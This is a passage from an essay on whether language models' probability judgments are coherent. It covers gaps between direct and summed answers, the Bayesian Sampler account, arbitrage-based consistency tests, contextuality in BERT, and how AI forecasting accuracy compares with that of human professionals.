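These gaps are not the kind that quantum probability would explain. The questions in each item are compatible, because a reliable check could settle them all together, and the model answers each one in a separate conversation, so no earlier answer can affect a later one. The models also do not share the human tendency to overrate conjunctions. On claims made of several parts, Haiku's direct answers tended to be higher than its own sums, but Gemini's tended to be lower. Most of the persistent gap varied from item to item, so subtracting a fixed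 amount would not correct it.

Some of the gaps do resemble Mersenne's position. When the prompt states every probability, the correct answer can be calculated from it, so a logically omniscient reasoner would make no errors. DeepSeek's persistent gap was larger on these items than on the verbal ones. It made a particularly clear mistake when asked what share of batteries would keep their capacity if technicians charged them all slowly, whichever production line they came from. DeepSeek answered 0.6735, which is the rate among batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly. Its answers to the component questions were all correct and implied 0.605. GLM made the same mistake about fast charging.

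Potash found no sign that longer reasoning reduces the gaps. When the same model used more reasoning on one wording of a question than on another, its gap was neither larger nor smaller on average. Longer reasoning might reduce the gaps if each extra step brought a model's credences closer together, as in Skipper and Bjerring's account of competence. But the number of tokens measures how much a model writes, and some of that writing may be steps that do not help.

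### Negations, conjunctions and paraphrases

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested whether older models' judgments satisfied several simple identities of probability theory. The judgments were often incoherent and deviated from the identities in the same systematic ways as people's. When Zhu and Griffiths asked about the same event repeatedly, the answers varied most for events of intermediate probability, as people's do.

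They connect both results to the Bayesian Sampler. With N imagined cases, the variance of the model's estimates is Np(1 − p)/(N + 2β)², which is greatest at p = 1/2. The model also predicts which identities should fail. Suppose A has probability 1/2 and splits evenly into "A and B" and "A and not-B". With N = 8 and β = 1, the average estimate is 0.50 for A and 0.30 for each part, so the parts add up to 0.60, while the estimates for A and not-A still add up to 1.

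By 2026, language models mostly passed simple checks of this kind. In Potash's tests, the probabilities that a model gave to an event and its negation, or to all the possible conditions, typically added up to within 0.02 of 1. Rewording still affected the results, and the standard deviation of the gap across paraphrases was about 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol and about 0.64 for Haiku.

Paleka and colleagues turned such checks into an arbitrage-based measure for forecasts, according to Potash, which connects consistency directly with sure loss. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.55 to "the bill passes", 0.30 to "it passes and the president signs it" and 0.35 to "it passes and the president does not sign it". A trader can sell the forecaster tickets on the last two events for 0.65 and buy a ticket on the first for 0.55. The payoffs always cancel, so the trader gains 0.10. The same kind of trade works if the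 forecaster gives two wordings of one question different probabilities. The test can be run before the bill's outcome is known, so it is useful for events far in the future.

### Contextuality in a language model

In *Quantum-Like Contextuality in Large Language Models*, Lo, Sadrzadeh and Mansfield (2024) tested BERT, an older language model that predicts missing words in a text, for contextuality. Probabilities are contextual when no joint distribution can reproduce them. The researchers designed a sentence pattern whose parts overlap like the contexts in a quantum experiment, filled it with words from Simple English Wikipedia, and recorded BERT's probability distributions for the resulting sentences.

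Some of these distributions were contextual, and they came from words with similar meanings. BERT represents each word as a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. Lo and colleagues derived an equation relating the degree of contextuality to the distance between these points, and found that this distance was the best statistical predictor of contextuality. One likely reason is that BERT assigns two similar words probabilities near 1/2 each, the same probability that "yes" has in the four-question state.

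BERT's probabilities estimate which word a writer would use in a gap, not whether the resulting sentence is true. BERT could give "apple" a probability of 0.6 even if the writer were describing a dream. A bookmaker could settle a bet on the missing word by checking the original text, but each version of the sentence is a different text with its own missing word. The results therefore concern the statistics of language and do not show that BERT has jointly inconsistent beliefs about fruit. Lo and colleagues draw a conclusion about methods instead, suggesting that quantum techniques may help with language tasks.

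### Coherence and forecasting skill

Language models now forecast about as well as very good human forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters from the forecasting platform Metaculus with the ten best AI bots. The professionals' team won by an average of 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie (p = 0.935), down from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Individual professionals still took the top four places in the ranking, and a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by about 12 points. The Forecasting Research Institute also found likely parity on a separate benchmark, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

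Accuracy scores compare each forecast with what happened, so they do not directly test whether a forecaster's probabilities are consistent with each other. A forecaster who gives 0.95 to a true statement and 0.15 to its negation is accurate, but the two probabilities add up to 1.1, so buying bets on both at those prices guarantees a loss. Giving 0.5 to every statement and its negation makes each pair add up to 1 but provides no information about which statements are true.

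However, within each of Potash's seven models, answers with larger gaps also tended to be further from the truth, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. This is partly unavoidable, because when a direct answer and a sum are far apart, at least one of them must be wrong. A large gap can therefore be a sign of an unreliable answer even when the truth is unknown, but it doesn't show which of the two is less accurate. When Gemini's two answers were far apart, the sum was closer to the truth in 64% of cases, compared with only 28% for Haiku. A small gap is weaker evidence of accuracy, since both answers can share the same error. GPT-6.1 Sol had the smallest average gap, but its average error was still 0.34.

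### Answers and internal beliefs

Potash's tests and the forecasting contests score the numbers a model gives. A model can produce coherent numbers without having had coherent credences beforehand. When a prompt states all the probabilities, the model can work out each answer by Bayes' theorem, as a programmed calculator could. It might also answer the direct question by working out the result for each condition and adding them up. The two answers would then agree because they came from the same calculation.

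Incoherent answers are just as hard to interpret. If the probability a model states changes with the wording of the question, the model may have a stable internal estimate that it reports unreliably, or it may construct a new estimate each time it reads a question, as Wang and Busemeyer suppose people do. Incoherence that persists across wordings is harder to explain by unreliable reporting, but it could still arise if different questions draw on different information, as in Elga and Rayo's account of fragmented belief.

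Researchers would need more evidence than the stated numbers to tell these cases apart. For example, they could search the network for a signal that tracks its estimate of X across different wordings, then alter the signal and see whether the model's answers and choices change accordingly. They could also check whether a model that gives X a probability of 0.4 acts on that number when choosing between options that depend on X.

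Only a model's answers matter to a bookmaker who trades against the prices it posts, or to a larger system that combines those answers. LawZero, an AI safety organisation, is designing such a system, called Scientist AI, which can answer a question by averaging over possible explanations of the evidence. LawZero trains the system's predictor to make the probabilities of those explanations consistent, whereas Potash's seven models had no such training. If a system of this kind used an ordinary model instead, it could reduce the effect of wording by asking several times, but the persistent gaps would remain in its conclusions.
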